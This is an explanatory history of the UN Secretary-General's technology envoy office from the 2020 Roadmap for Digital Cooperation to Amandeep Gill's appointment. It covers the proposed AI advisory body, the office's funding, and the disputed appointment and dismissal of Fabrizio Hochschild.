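# The UN technology envoy's office from the 2020 Roadmap to Amandeep Gill's appointment in 2022

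## How the technology envoy post was created and what it was meant to do

The Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology was the United Nations' senior official for digital issues from 2021 to 2024. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the post in June 2020 in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a report on how governments, companies and the UN should handle the internet, artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technologies. In January 2021 he gave the job to Fabrizio Hochschild, a Chilean who had spent his career in the UN. Guterres put Hochschild on leave within a week, after complaints about his treatment of staff, and dismissed him a year later. An acting head ran the Office of the Envoy, a small staff in New York, until Guterres appointed the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill in June 2022. The office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January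 2025, and Gill stayed on to lead it.

An envoy of the Secretary-General is somebody he appoints to act for him on one country, conflict or subject. The UN already had an envoy for youth, for example. An envoy has the Secretary-General's authority but no founding treaty, no governing council of member states and often only a handful of staff. This is a handicap in digital policy, because other parts of the UN were already working on it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works on technical standards and internet access. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, was by 2020 drafting an international text on the ethics of AI. Each has its own treaty, its own budget and a head whom member states elect. The Secretary-General cannot give either agency orders, so an envoy acting in his name could not do so either.

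### The High-level Panel and its follow-up

Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. He said in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* that existing international cooperation was "unequal to the challenge" of digital change. He asked the Panel to find gaps in policy and research and to propose ways of working together across borders. Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba co-chaired it. The other eighteen members included ministers from Norway, Botswana and the United Arab Emirates, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf and the economist Jean Tirole, all serving in a personal capacity. Donors paid for a small secretariat in New York and Geneva, which Gill ran with Jovan Kurbalija, a Serbian specialist in digital diplomacy.

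The Panel reported in June 2019. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* reprints its eleven recommendations, which range from affordable internet access for every adult to a ban on leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. The members could not agree on one institutional design and offered three. The first was a strengthened Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, which makes no binding decisions. The second was a looser network of groups that would write norms issue by issue. The third would treat the digital world as a commons, somewhat as states treat the sea or outer space. All three were "multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts would take part alongside governments.

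Guterres chose the person to follow up the Panel's report two months before the Panel delivered it. On 18 April 2019 he made Hochschild his special adviser on preparations for the UN's 75th anniversary, with the rank of under-secretary-general. According to the United Nations' *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile* (2019), Hochschild would "also continue" to support Guterres on frontier technologies and see to the Panel's follow-up. He was already involved in this work. Since 2017 he had been assistant secretary-general for strategic coordination in Guterres's office, a job whose holder oversaw the unit that coordinated the UN's 2018 technology strategy. *UN Member States Call for Technology Governance*, a report by the sustainable development think tank IISD, describes him presenting the strategy and the Panel's timetable to governments while the Panel was still at work.

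The rest of his career had little to do with technology. He joined the UN refugee agency in Sudan in 1988 and later served in Jerusalem, Bosnia, Timor-Leste, Serbia and Tanzania, among other places. He ran field operations for the UN human rights office in Geneva from 2005 to 2009 and then, until 2012, headed the division in New York that handled personnel for field missions. From 2013 he led the UN's development and humanitarian work in Colombia, and in 2016 he was a deputy head of the peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic.

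The anniversary office's staff began the follow-up to the technology report by writing to people who might care about its recommendations. UN documents give different figures for how many they contacted and how many replied. In a progress summary from late 2019, the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the follow-up team reported emailing over 400 stakeholders and receiving written replies from more than eighty. In the Roadmap itself, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), Guterres wrote that the UN had contacted member states and over 300 other entities, and that more than 100 had replied. A UN web page on the process, also called *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, gives the figure of 100 too, but includes member states in it and describes all of them as volunteering for the discussions. Late replies would account for the rise from eighty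 to a hundred. The gap between 400 and 300 may come from counting member states separately, though neither document explains it.

The team chose some of the volunteers as "champions" to lead eight round tables of experts, which would discuss the recommendations. It looked for experience, earlier involvement with the Panel, and a spread of regions and types of organisation. Under the plan in the progress summary, each recommendation would have three champions, one from the UN and two from governments, industry, civil society or academia, working with ten to twenty "key constituents". Digital Watch describes the champions simply as national governments, which does not fit that plan. One round table dealt with AI. The UN trade and development body, UNCTAD, was among the key constituents.

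The groups were to hold their first meetings online in December 2019. Each had to agree on an outcome it could realistically achieve by the General Assembly session of September 2020, set milestones, and identify who else should take part. The groups had no power to make decisions, and their conclusions went to Guterres as advice for the Roadmap.

By then the team knew where governments would resist. In its progress summary, it reported enthusiasm for internet access and training, but trouble over security and over any new architecture for digital cooperation, where larger countries disliked the political commitments the Panel had proposed. Many smaller states wanted those commitments but were reluctant to oppose a major power. Guterres seems to have adjusted his plans in response. In November 2019 he promised to consult on a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security and bring it forward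 the following September. In the Roadmap, half a year later, he said only that the UN would keep exploring with member states "whether and how" to pursue such a statement. On architecture, he backed improvements to the IGF, the option with the most support in the replies, and left the other designs to further talks.

Guterres launched the Roadmap on 11 June 2020. Most of it goes through the Panel's recommendations one at a time, and the last part sets out what he and others would do in eight areas, roughly one for each round table: internet access for everybody by 2030; digital public goods, such as open software and open data; the inclusion of people whom technology leaves behind; training and other help for governments; human rights online; AI, where he proposed an advisory body; trust and security; and the arrangements for digital cooperation. The envoy appears before these, in a short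 passage on the UN as "convener and platform".

### The envoy's job in successive versions

Between 2018 and January 2021 the UN published at least six descriptions of what a technology envoy would do, all of them different. Guterres raised the idea in the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), an internal plan for the UN system, where he wrote that he "may consider" an envoy once the Panel had finished, to improve dealings between the UN and the technology industry. He sounds keener on the UN's web page about the strategy, *Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies*. There, he would "explore the appointment" as a first step, and the envoy would advise him on emerging technologies and support existing initiatives on his behalf. The UN never quite chose between these rather different jobs of go-between with companies and in-house adviser.

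The Panel asked Guterres to open a consultation on new mechanisms for digital cooperation and said it understood he "may appoint" an envoy as part of that, but it did not formally recommend one. Elsewhere, its report gave the most ambitious version of the role. As the envoy's successor office quotes it in the United Nations' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the envoy could watch for future problems, provide "light-touch coordination" of multi-stakeholder work, coordinate the digital efforts of UN bodies, and work with states and businesses to "support compliance with agreed norms". That last task, which would have involved asking governments and companies whether they were keeping their commitments, appears in none of Guterres's own versions of the role.

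Guterres made the first firm promise in Berlin in November 2019. "I will soon appoint a Technology Envoy", he said in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Internet Governance Forum*. The appointment came fourteen months later. The envoy would work with governments, industry and civil society to help "advance international frameworks" and narrow social divides. Compliance was no longer part of the role, but the envoy would still have had some part in making rules.

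In paragraphs 73 to 75 of the Roadmap, Guterres narrowed the job again. He intended to appoint an envoy in 2021 to advise the UN's senior leadership on technology trends and so guide the UN's strategy. The envoy would also be an "advocate and focal point" for digital cooperation, giving governments, companies and civil society a "first port of call" in the UN system. The envoy's duties no longer included the frameworks or the coordination of UN bodies. Guterres promised to map the UN's scattered digital work and look for ways to consolidate it, but he gave that task to "the Organization" as a whole.

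Kurbalija's *Digital Roadmap* ranks the Roadmap's promises by how strongly Secretary-General Guterres committed himself to them. Among the promises he made himself, the envoy ("I intend to appoint") ranks second, after a coalition on digital inclusion ("I will establish") and ahead of the AI advisory body.

According to the United Nations' announcement of 22 January 2021, *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*, the envoy would "lead the implementation" of the Roadmap in close consultation with governments, industry and civil society. The envoy would also "complement" other UN bodies' existing work on technology.

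Leading was a stronger role than advising in one sense, because people could now judge the envoy against a list of actions. But Guterres had already assigned many of those actions to others. ITU and the UN Development Programme were to lead a new facility for digital training. ITU and UNICEF, the children's agency, already had a joint project to connect every school to the internet. The UN human rights office was to write guidance on checking new technologies for harm to human rights. An envoy could call these bodies together, press them for progress and tell the Secretary-General which were late. No version of the mandate allowed the envoy to take a project away from ITU, move UNESCO's money or overrule either of them on policy. According to the United Nations account of the office's work, it was to coordinate the Roadmap with "full respect for the mandates of different United Nations entities".

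Member states had not given the post a separate basis either. In their September 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, they pledged to improve digital cooperation and agreed that the UN could provide a platform for all stakeholders to discuss it, but they did not create an envoy.

One argument for a weak post is that a convener who didn't threaten anyone's authority may have been the only kind of envoy Guterres could appoint without a fight. He had insisted since 2018 that the UN's work on new technologies was "not a new mandate", and large states were already wary of new digital commitments. But a weak post also meant that the envoy would depend heavily on personal standing with agency heads and ministers, who had no obligation to listen.

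### Money and staff

The envoy's office relied on extrabudgetary funding, meaning voluntary donations from states and foundations. The UN's regular budget, which member states finance through compulsory contributions, did not cover the post.

Its staff came from the anniversary office, known as the UN75 office. PassBlue, an independent news site that covers the UN, reports in *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* that a "digital cooperation unit" in that office produced the Roadmap for Guterres. The unit had no formal directive, but it wrote a confidential proposal that, according to PassBlue, eventually led to Hochschild's next job when the UN75 office closed.

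POLITICO saw what may be the same document, a project proposal dated July 2020 for raising money from member states. It put the total budget of the envoy's office at $3,280,574, though POLITICO did not report how many months that covered. The proposal also showed that UN75 money was paying the salaries of people setting up the new office in the second half of 2020. Hochschild did much of the fundraising for the post himself and then received it, which diplomats later held against him.

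The proposal budgeted $35,117 a month, or $421,404 a year, for the envoy. POLITICO reported that this was more than double the gross base salary of an under-secretary-general, which was $200,998 in 2020. The comparison probably exaggerates what the envoy would have earned. Officials of that rank receive a location adjustment on top of base pay, as PassBlue pointed out, and the rates that UN budget officers use for a post normally include pension contributions and other staff costs.

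POLITICO listed the states that had paid for the UN's earlier technology initiatives as Switzerland, China, the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Qatar, Denmark, Finland, the United Kingdom, Germany and Israel. The Gates Foundation and the Alibaba Foundation, each with ties to one of the Panel's chairs, had also contributed. PassBlue reported in autumn 2021 that the money for the envoy's post came mainly from European countries and foundations.

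The office started small, with three people who moved over from the UN75 office. PassBlue reported that the office's budget began in February 2021. A UN spokesperson told POLITICO that the money would last until 31 December 2021 and that the office was still raising more. PassBlue's reporting suggested that, for the longer term, the UN wanted an envoy who could bring funding or win enough support in the General Assembly for member states to pay for the post.

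## The plan for a UN advisory body on artificial intelligence

The Panel did not ask for an advisory body on AI. Guterres reprinted its recommendation on the subject, numbered 3C, in a footnote to the United Nations Roadmap. The Panel wanted engineers to design "autonomous intelligent systems" whose decisions can be explained, and it wanted humans to be accountable for using them. Auditors and certification schemes would check the systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments, companies and other groups would write together. The Panel also said that nobody should leave life-and-death decisions to machines, and it called for more work on what principles such as transparency and freedom from bias would require in different settings.

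The recommendation was ambitious but vague about enforcement, naming no auditor and setting no penalty for a system that failed. Whoever took it up would have to decide whether the UN should write the standards, help others agree on them or leave the matter to existing bodies.

### The AI round table

Organisations that sent written comments in 2019 generally agreed on ethical and human-centred AI, according to the United Nations follow-up team's summary. They had more to say about who was missing from the debate. They said the people shaping AI regulation came from rich countries with plenty of data, although the Global South had the most to gain and the most to lose. They also complained about "ethics dumping", in which developers try out risky systems on vulnerable groups or in poorer countries, and asked for help with writing AI policy. On autonomous weapons, respondents wanted people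 to keep some role in any use of force, principles to define that role, and safeguards against machines accidentally escalating a conflict.

The round table on AI first met on 16 December 2019. It had six champions, twice the planned number. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, the institute worked alongside the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, Hochschild's office and UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's data innovation lab. The institute is an American non-profit known for its work on the dangers of advanced AI.

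The champions recommended a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation. It would build capacity around the world to develop and use AI, include people left out of global discussions, and promote the use of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. None of these aims is about the dangers of AI, which is surprising because the champions included the Future of Life Institute. The institute listed risk identification and mitigation first when it later sent the UN its views on the Global Digital Compact. The champions may have picked aims that two governments and three parts of the UN could all support.

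It is hard to tell how much of the idea came from outside experts, because Hochschild's office both drafted the Roadmap and helped lead the group whose advice Guterres took up in it.

One outside participant, ICT4Peace, published its arguments. The Swiss foundation, which works on technology and conflict, was a key constituent in the AI group. Its founder, Daniel Stauffacher, urged the others to start from the principles that companies, academics, civil society and governments had already written, and pointed them to three analyses of more than 80 such sets of principles. He recommended looking at cases where states had used "smart regulations". He also wanted the UN to become an "anchor of ethics" for AI, and asked how it could oversee algorithms on ethical grounds.

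In its earlier submission to the Panel, ICT4Peace had proposed a UN-level body for technology and AI with a much broader role than the one the champions recommended. The body would set principles for responsible research in AI, biotechnology, 5G and molecular nanotechnology, coordinate their implementation, and discuss what these technologies meant for peace and security. The foundation also asked states to extend their talks on autonomous weapons to autonomous cyber weapons, and argued that the Human Rights Council should take up autonomous weapons in law enforcement.

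### What Guterres proposed

Guterres opened the AI part of the United Nations Roadmap with a forecast, made before the pandemic, that AI would add nearly $4 trillion in value to global markets by 2022. He then warned that autonomous weapons might take life-and-death decisions without a human, that people had used deepfakes, or synthetic media, to influence public opinion, and that facial recognition and digital identification could erode human rights and deepen discrimination. He wrote that the Panel's recommendation had drawn "hundreds of responses", which is hard to reconcile with the hundred or so organisations that replied to the whole report, unless he was counting individual comments.

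His main concern was a gap in international coordination, and he described three problems. One was that developing countries were absent from most prominent AI forums or had little voice in them. His examples of these forums, given in a footnote, were the Global Partnership on AI, led mainly by like-minded governments; the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which supported the efforts of the organization's mostly rich member countries; the engineers' association IEEE, which was setting technical norms; and the Partnership on AI, which brought its corporate founders together with civil society.

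The next problem was that organisations, states and international bodies had published more than 160 sets of principles on AI ethics and governance, with no common platform to connect these efforts. This makes the work hard for everyone to follow, and a ministry with two or three people working on technology cannot read all the principles or attend all the meetings. Finally, public administrations needed more expertise to oversee AI and use it well. ITU already ran an annual summit, AI for Good, to help with this, but Guterres thought governments would keep missing opportunities without "a broader, more systematic attempt".

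In paragraphs 88 and 89, Guterres proposed the advisory body as a remedy. Its members would be member states, relevant UN bodies, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. They would advise him and "the international community" on AI that was trustworthy, based on human rights, safe and sustainable, and that promoted peace. They could also share good practice, exchange views on standards and compliance, and publicise the work of other UN bodies. Guterres did not say how many members there would be, who would choose them or who would pay. He also did not set a date for the body, although he had named a year for the envoy's appointment.

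Guterres's plan was far from the Panel's recommendation 3C, under which auditors would have checked AI systems against common standards. Members of his advisory body would instead discuss other people's efforts to do so. He made the UN human rights office responsible for the nearest thing to an audit, the guidance on checking new technologies for harm to human rights.

There were good reasons for the change. An adviser to the Secretary-General has no power to certify commercial products, and the follow-up team had found governments more interested in access and training than in new commitments. The written comments on AI had also focused on the absence of the Global South. But inclusion was a poor substitute for accountability, because a developing country with a seat on the advisory body would still have had no assurance that the AI systems it bought worked as their makers promised.

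The plan kept safety as one of the qualities AI ought to have, but Guterres attached no task to it, such as testing systems or tracking accidents. He also repeated his call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He left that matter to the talks member states were already holding under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. This was probably prudent, since governments were unlikely to negotiate over military systems in front of companies and campaigners, and a second forum might have given opponents of a ban an excuse to stall the existing talks. But it meant that the one new institution Guterres proposed for AI would not deal with the most concrete demand in recommendation 3C.

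### Overlap with UNESCO, ITU and others

The best argument for the body was its potential membership. The Future of Life Institute described the UN as the one organisation where all countries can take part in a conversation about AI governance. China and most African states belonged to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. A body under the Secretary-General could have included all of these countries, along with the companies. Guterres argued in the United Nations Roadmap that companies, engineers and civil society had to be involved from the beginning for policies to be realistic. He could also set up an advisory group without negotiating a treaty, and governments could ignore advice they disliked.

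The UN already had a good deal of AI work under way. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) describes an online meeting on 29 July 2020, seven weeks after the Roadmap's launch, where senior officials from across the UN system discussed some of this work. In 2019, UNESCO's member states had asked the organization to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which would be the first global standard-setting text on the subject. An expert group had published a draft in May 2020, and governments would consider adopting the final version in 2021.

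The officials liked the draft and wanted it to go further. Several thought the UN should call more assertively for a stronger international legal framework. Others asked that companies carry out due diligence and that developers and users assess a system's likely effects in advance. These measures resemble the audits and human accountability that the Panel had called for, so UNESCO was now taking up much of recommendation 3C. Hochschild's office knew this work well because it was one of the twelve UN bodies that drafted the UN system's joint comments on the text.

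ITU already had a role in the other half of the agenda. In 2019 the heads of the UN agencies had endorsed a plan, led by ITU, to help countries develop their AI capacity. Preetam Maloor, who ran ITU's emerging technologies division, told the meeting that ITU was mapping existing AI initiatives to find gaps. ITU was also working with the UN Environment Programme to take stock of AI resources inside and outside the UN, and was working towards a catalogue of AI tools and data sets.

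At the same meeting, before Maloor spoke, the officials had also discussed forming an inter-agency working party on AI that UNESCO might coordinate. They supported the idea but differed on its scope. Some wanted to limit it to AI ethics, while others wanted to add data protection, biotechnology or all the issues in the Roadmap. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, they stressed the need to avoid duplication and to fit in with existing initiatives. They were speaking about UN work on AI in general, and the minutes record no objection to the advisory body itself, but the same concern applies to it.

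Guterres had already addressed overlap with existing bodies in the United Nations Roadmap, where he wrote that the advisory body would work while "taking into account existing mandates and institutions". As a champion, UNESCO had also helped to recommend the body, so it presumably did not see it as a rival. This is a fairly convincing answer on UNESCO. UNESCO was preparing a text for governments to adopt, and the proposed inter-agency group would consist of UN officials. Neither the text nor the group would give companies and academics a standing place beside governments.

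It is harder to argue that the new body would not duplicate ITU's work. ITU already provided training and capacity-building, its summit already brought researchers and companies together, and its catalogue would do some of the sharing Guterres intended for the new body. The OECD's observatory and the Global Partnership overlapped with the proposal in similar ways, though they had narrower memberships. France, which championed the UN proposal, had founded the Global Partnership with Canada and evidently saw room for both. Guterres never set out a division of labour in which an existing organisation would give up a task because the advisory body had taken it on.

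### The consultations

Governments, civil society groups and UN bodies held a series of consultations on AI during 2020, including one in Riyadh in October as part of Saudi Arabia's Global AI Summit. The Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia hosts key meeting to discuss establishment of UN advisory body* (2020) describes it as a preliminary discussion of whether forming such a body was feasible. This was a surprisingly cautious question, since Guterres had announced four months earlier that he intended to form the body. Yet the newspaper also wrote that the body would "lead all artificial intelligence efforts", a much bigger role than the advisory one in the Roadmap.

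Yu Ping Chan, a senior programme officer in what was evidently Hochschild's office, opened the session. Contributing countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Ethiopia. The remarks in the Saudi Gazette's report had little to do with the design of a UN body. Mishari Al-Mishari of Saudi Arabia's National Information Center called data the fuel and AI the engine. Bruce Walker Ferguson, president of the American University of Iraq, Sulaimani, talked about cheaper and more efficient education. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, came closest to the subject, saying that everyone needed to engage with AI because it would affect everyone. The report mentions no decision on members, funding or a start date.

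The consultations also contributed to the *Resource Guide on AI Strategies*, which lists existing ethical frameworks, policies and strategies at national, regional and international level. A UN task team on science and technology prepared the guide under the leadership of the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, with material from UN bodies and participants in the consultations. The guide partly addresses the problem of 160 scattered sets of principles by helping officials find out what exists, but it does not help their countries take part in writing new ones.

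By the spring of 2021 Hochschild was on leave, and his former staff were reporting on the Roadmap. Their progress update for a General Assembly debate on 27 April, the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), has one paragraph on AI. Consultations on the advisory body "continue", they wrote, including through a page on SparkBlue, an online platform where stakeholders could comment. They did not name a lead agency or a next step for the body. They were more specific about other work. ITU was leading a group on minimum standards of internet access and expected first results by the middle of the year. UN Women was working on measures of digital inclusion with Mexico and Canada, and had expert meetings planned for April and June.

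Guterres had still not formed the body when he appointed Gill in June 2022. In September 2021 he had named the regulation of AI as a possible subject for his proposed Global Digital Compact. That November, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which gave the UN an agreed text on principles. Both developments weakened the case for a body that would mainly exchange views on principles, but they left open how governments with little expertise would apply the principles and who would bring companies into the discussion.

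Guterres finally formed the AI advisory body in October 2023, with 39 members who served in a personal capacity rather than for governments or companies. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, traced the body back to the Roadmap and recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. Member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact that September. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes the resulting Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance as "interlinked". The scientists report to the General Assembly and to the Dialogue, where governments meet for two days each year, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*. The article also defends the Dialogue much as Guterres had defended the advisory body in 2020, as a place for the many countries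 that the OECD and similar groups leave out. The General Assembly held a briefing on the Scientific Panel on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), and the Dialogue opened on 6 July (UN Transcripts, *Media stakeout*, 2026).

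## The dispute over Hochschild's appointment and his removal

In the autumn of 2020, while the consultations on AI continued, Guterres's office was choosing the envoy who would take them over. It issued no public call for candidates and did not explain how it would decide. Governments and civil society groups had to guess at the procedure, and they disagreed about who should get the job.

### Who should be envoy

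On 22 October 2020 eleven organisations wrote to Guterres about the selection of the envoy. They included the digital rights group Access Now, the Internet Society, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) and the Future of Life Institute, which had helped lead the round table on AI. In their *Letter of intent for engagement with the UN SG's Digital Cooperation efforts* (2020), they offered to work with the future envoy but complained of "limited overall engagement and consultation" on the selection. The copy that APC published has only nine names, presumably because two groups signed late.

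The letter is about procedure, and the signatories did not say what sort of person they wanted. PassBlue reports that APC asked Guterres that October for somebody with technology expertise, but that request appears in a follow-up of 16 November, the *Non-State Actors’ Position Paper on the appointment of the UN Tech Envoy* (2020), which the World Wide Web Foundation coordinated and eighty organisations signed. These organisations asked for a timeline and an explanation of how outsiders could take part. They wanted the UN to vet candidates for expertise in internet governance, digital technologies and human rights, and expected the envoy to understand how engineers set the internet's technical standards. They also wanted a "respected convenor" with a solid understanding of the UN, so their criteria did not rule out an insider.

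They had a broader idea of the job than Guterres did. They thought the envoy should also monitor the UN's partnerships with technology companies, including whether anyone had checked them for conflicts of interest and effects on human rights.

Access Now, which did much of the drafting, counted 89 signatories by the time it reviewed the campaign. It found "little to no transparency" in the selection and complained that the IGF's annual meeting that November included no open discussion of the post. The groups held their own discussion during a networking break. Hochschild moderated the meeting's main session on digital cooperation. Laura O'Brien, who handled UN advocacy for Access Now, told POLITICO that the groups never received a reply to their October letter.

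European governments cared more about the person. According to PassBlue, they hoped for a strong advocate on technology policy who would press for regulation and accountability while protecting free speech. Some countries asked Guterres to look outside the UN. POLITICO named four people whom governments had put forward:

- Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia
- Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish member of the European Parliament
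- Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who had moved to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center
- Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who had run the Panel's secretariat

Two former UN staff members and three diplomats told POLITICO that the UN interviewed none of the candidates governments had nominated. A Western diplomat told PassBlue that the UN would normally have asked member states to submit qualified candidates, particularly women. If both reports are right, governments nominated these candidates without being asked.

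An outsider with political standing, such as a former president, would probably have found it easier to reach ministers and chief executives. But someone new to the UN would have needed time to learn how to get ITU and UNESCO to cooperate, and a politician known for European-style regulation might have made the United States or China suspicious. Gill was somewhere between an outsider and an insider, since he was a national diplomat who already knew the Panel's work and the people around it.

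Guterres announced on 22 January 2021 that he had chosen Hochschild. The United Nations announcement emphasized his "diversified senior leadership experience", most of it in field operations and management. Hochschild wrote on Twitter that day that he was "a relative newcomer to the tech field" and would be guided by the hopes and needs of the people he had worked alongside, such as survivors of war and poverty.

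Three days later, a journalist asked Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, what expert qualifications the new envoy had. According to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, Dujarric replied that Hochschild had dealt with the issue "for a bit of time within the UN" and could bring governments and companies together. He also said Hochschild "fully understands" how to use the UN as a convener.

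This is a reasonable defence of Hochschild himself, since most of the envoy's job was convening, and "newcomer" understated the experience of someone who had worked on the UN's technology strategy and the Panel's follow-up. Even Global Partners Digital, a British-based group critical of the process, wrote in *Will the UN Step Up Transparency on the Tech Envoy Selection Process?* (2022) that many people saw him as the architect of both the strategy and the Panel. At least some of those who had asked for an open process were happy with his appointment, even though the process had been closed. APC, which had signed the letter and the position paper, congratulated him and called his expertise in development and rights an asset. Anriette Esterhuysen, who chaired the IGF's advisory group, called him "an excellent choice" in a message to the group, *Secretary-General appoints Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild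 Drummond of Chile as his Envoy* (2021).

Dujarric's answer is much weaker as a defence of the process, because it gives no reason for not holding interviews. If the ability to convene was the criterion, Ilves or Gill could also have made a good case, and interviews would have let Guterres's office compare the candidates.

The lack of competition also made Hochschild's fundraising look worse. His former staff told POLITICO that he had personally lobbied member states to support the new post and begun raising money for it. A diplomat in Geneva called this "a little bit egregious", because Hochschild had no guaranteed UN job after the anniversary and had in effect helped create one for himself.

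Hochschild may have asked governments for the money simply because somebody had to, and he was the obvious official as the person in charge of the Panel's follow-up. But he then had a stake in the outcome and months of contact with the donors. A competition run by other people would have reduced this advantage, and the governments whose candidates never got an interview had some reason to feel that the result had been settled in advance.

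### What Guterres's staff knew

Before the announcement, women who had worked under Hochschild had filed formal complaints with the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN's internal investigator. POLITICO reported that the complaints alleged discrimination, harassment, sexual harassment and abuse of authority. Michelle Nichols of Reuters reported that they concerned abuse of authority and harassment, including bullying, in 2019 and 2020. Hochschild denied the allegations and told POLITICO they were "unfounded".

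News outlets disagree about how many women complained and when. POLITICO reported that three former subordinates filed complaints in December 2020 and early January 2021. Nichols also reported three. PassBlue knew of four complaints, two from December and two from January. AP dated the first three to early January and cited unnamed officials who said dozens more followed. All these figures come from anonymous sources describing a confidential process, so small differences are expected. The "dozens" are harder to judge because no other outlet gives a similar figure and AP did not say how many separate people had complained.

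On 27 January, five days after Hochschild's appointment, the UN told him it would put him on administrative leave. He told Nichols the next day that he had only just learned of the complaints, did not know what they were based on and would cooperate fully.

Guterres said that he had not known either. Dujarric told PassBlue on 26 January that Guterres had learned of the allegations that day. Guterres gave the same date at a press conference on 28 January, which The Independent covered in *UN puts new tech envoy on leave after sexual harassment allegations*. Yet Dujarric told Nichols that Guterres "was informed on 27 January", and his office later gave POLITICO that date too. The one-day difference may not mean much, since Guterres could have heard of the allegations on 26 January, when PassBlue was asking about them, and received formal notice from OIOS the next day. On either date, he would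 have learned of them after making the appointment.

Guterres's staff had heard concerns about Hochschild's office six weeks before his appointment was announced. On 11 December 2020, a woman who had worked for Hochschild emailed a member of the office of Guterres's chef de cabinet, the official who runs the secretary-general's executive office, to ask for advice on making a complaint. According to POLITICO, which saw the email, she wrote that "too many people" working under Hochschild were asking her how to cope. The aide sent her a contact in the UN office that gives staff legal help, and mentioned an earlier conversation, apparently between the two of them, about the options available.

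Nichols also saw correspondence, and reported that staff in Guterres's executive office knew in December that one of the women planned a formal complaint. This may well be the same exchange, in which case the two reports don't independently confirm each other. According to The Hill's *UN tech envoy out after investigation into workplace misconduct*, which summarises a later POLITICO article, the chief of Cabinet answered the emails personally. In POLITICO's own earlier and fuller account, an aide replied. The difference matters because the chief of Cabinet would have been much more likely than an aide to discuss the emails with Guterres.

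The correspondence therefore shows that Guterres's office had some warning, but it doesn't contradict his statement about himself, since neither outlet reported a message to or from him. The aide may have had a decent reason for keeping quiet, because a woman who asks for advice before filing a complaint has not necessarily agreed to let the accused man's superior know. Current and former staff were less charitable, telling POLITICO that well-connected senior UN officials advance easily and get the benefit of the doubt.

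OIOS knew more than the aide did. People familiar with the investigation told POLITICO that OIOS had interviewed the complainants in early and mid-January, before the appointment, but Guterres's office said he triggered an investigation after learning of the complaints on 27 January. The interviews may have been a preliminary step before the full investigation. Dujarric stressed that OIOS is independent of the Secretariat, which might explain why it did not volunteer the information. It would not explain why nobody checked with OIOS before Guterres announced a senior appointment or, if somebody did, why the answer made no difference. The UN has not publicly explained what vetting took place. The available evidence supports a failure of vetting better than it supports the charge that Guterres knowingly promoted a man under investigation.

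### The investigation and the dismissal

Guterres told reporters that he hoped OIOS would work quickly, and Dujarric said he had asked it to treat the case as a priority. The case took a year, during which Hochschild did no further work as envoy but remained an under-secretary-general and drew most of his salary. The Hill, citing POLITICO, reported that the affair complicated the search for donors to fund the post.

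In July 2021, as the investigation seemed to be ending, some of Hochschild's former anniversary staff wrote a letter describing him as an exceptional manager who had helped many of them grow professionally. People the organisers had approached told PassBlue that about a hundred current and former colleagues signed it. Other sources suggested that far fewer senior people had signed.

OIOS passed its findings to the UN's human resources and management departments in August. PassBlue's sources said the investigators had confirmed evidence supporting some of the complaints. By November Hochschild was challenging the findings and refusing to resign. In December the UN decided not to renew his contract, which was due to end on 31 December. He appealed, and the UN extended the contract to 31 January 2022, according to documents PassBlue saw from the UN Dispute Tribunal, the internal court where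 staff can contest employment decisions.

On 26 January 2022, when Hochschild's extended contract had only five days left, Dujarric announced that the UN had "separated" him from its service. The UN could have let the contract run out, so the timing suggests that it wanted to impose a penalty, and Hochschild's supporters called the decision a "sanction". Dujarric would not give the reasons because the process was confidential. He also did not explain why it had taken a year, according to NDTV's *Let's Part Ways* (2022).

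Hochschild replied on Twitter the same day. According to AP, he said media reports of sexual harassment and financial misconduct were false and "did not hold up in the investigation". He apologised, writing that his "eagerness to deliver" had led some people to see him as overbearing and over-demanding. He also said the UN had undermined his "most basic due process rights", though AP's report gives no details.

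That night 33 current and former colleagues released a letter in his defence. They included Andrew Gilmour, a former assistant secretary-general for human rights, and Michael Moeller, who had headed the UN office in Geneva. They blamed a media campaign for the dismissal and called the penalty disproportionate to the conduct at issue, which they said "related to the management of human resources in his office". They and Hochschild disputed the UN's description of that conduct.

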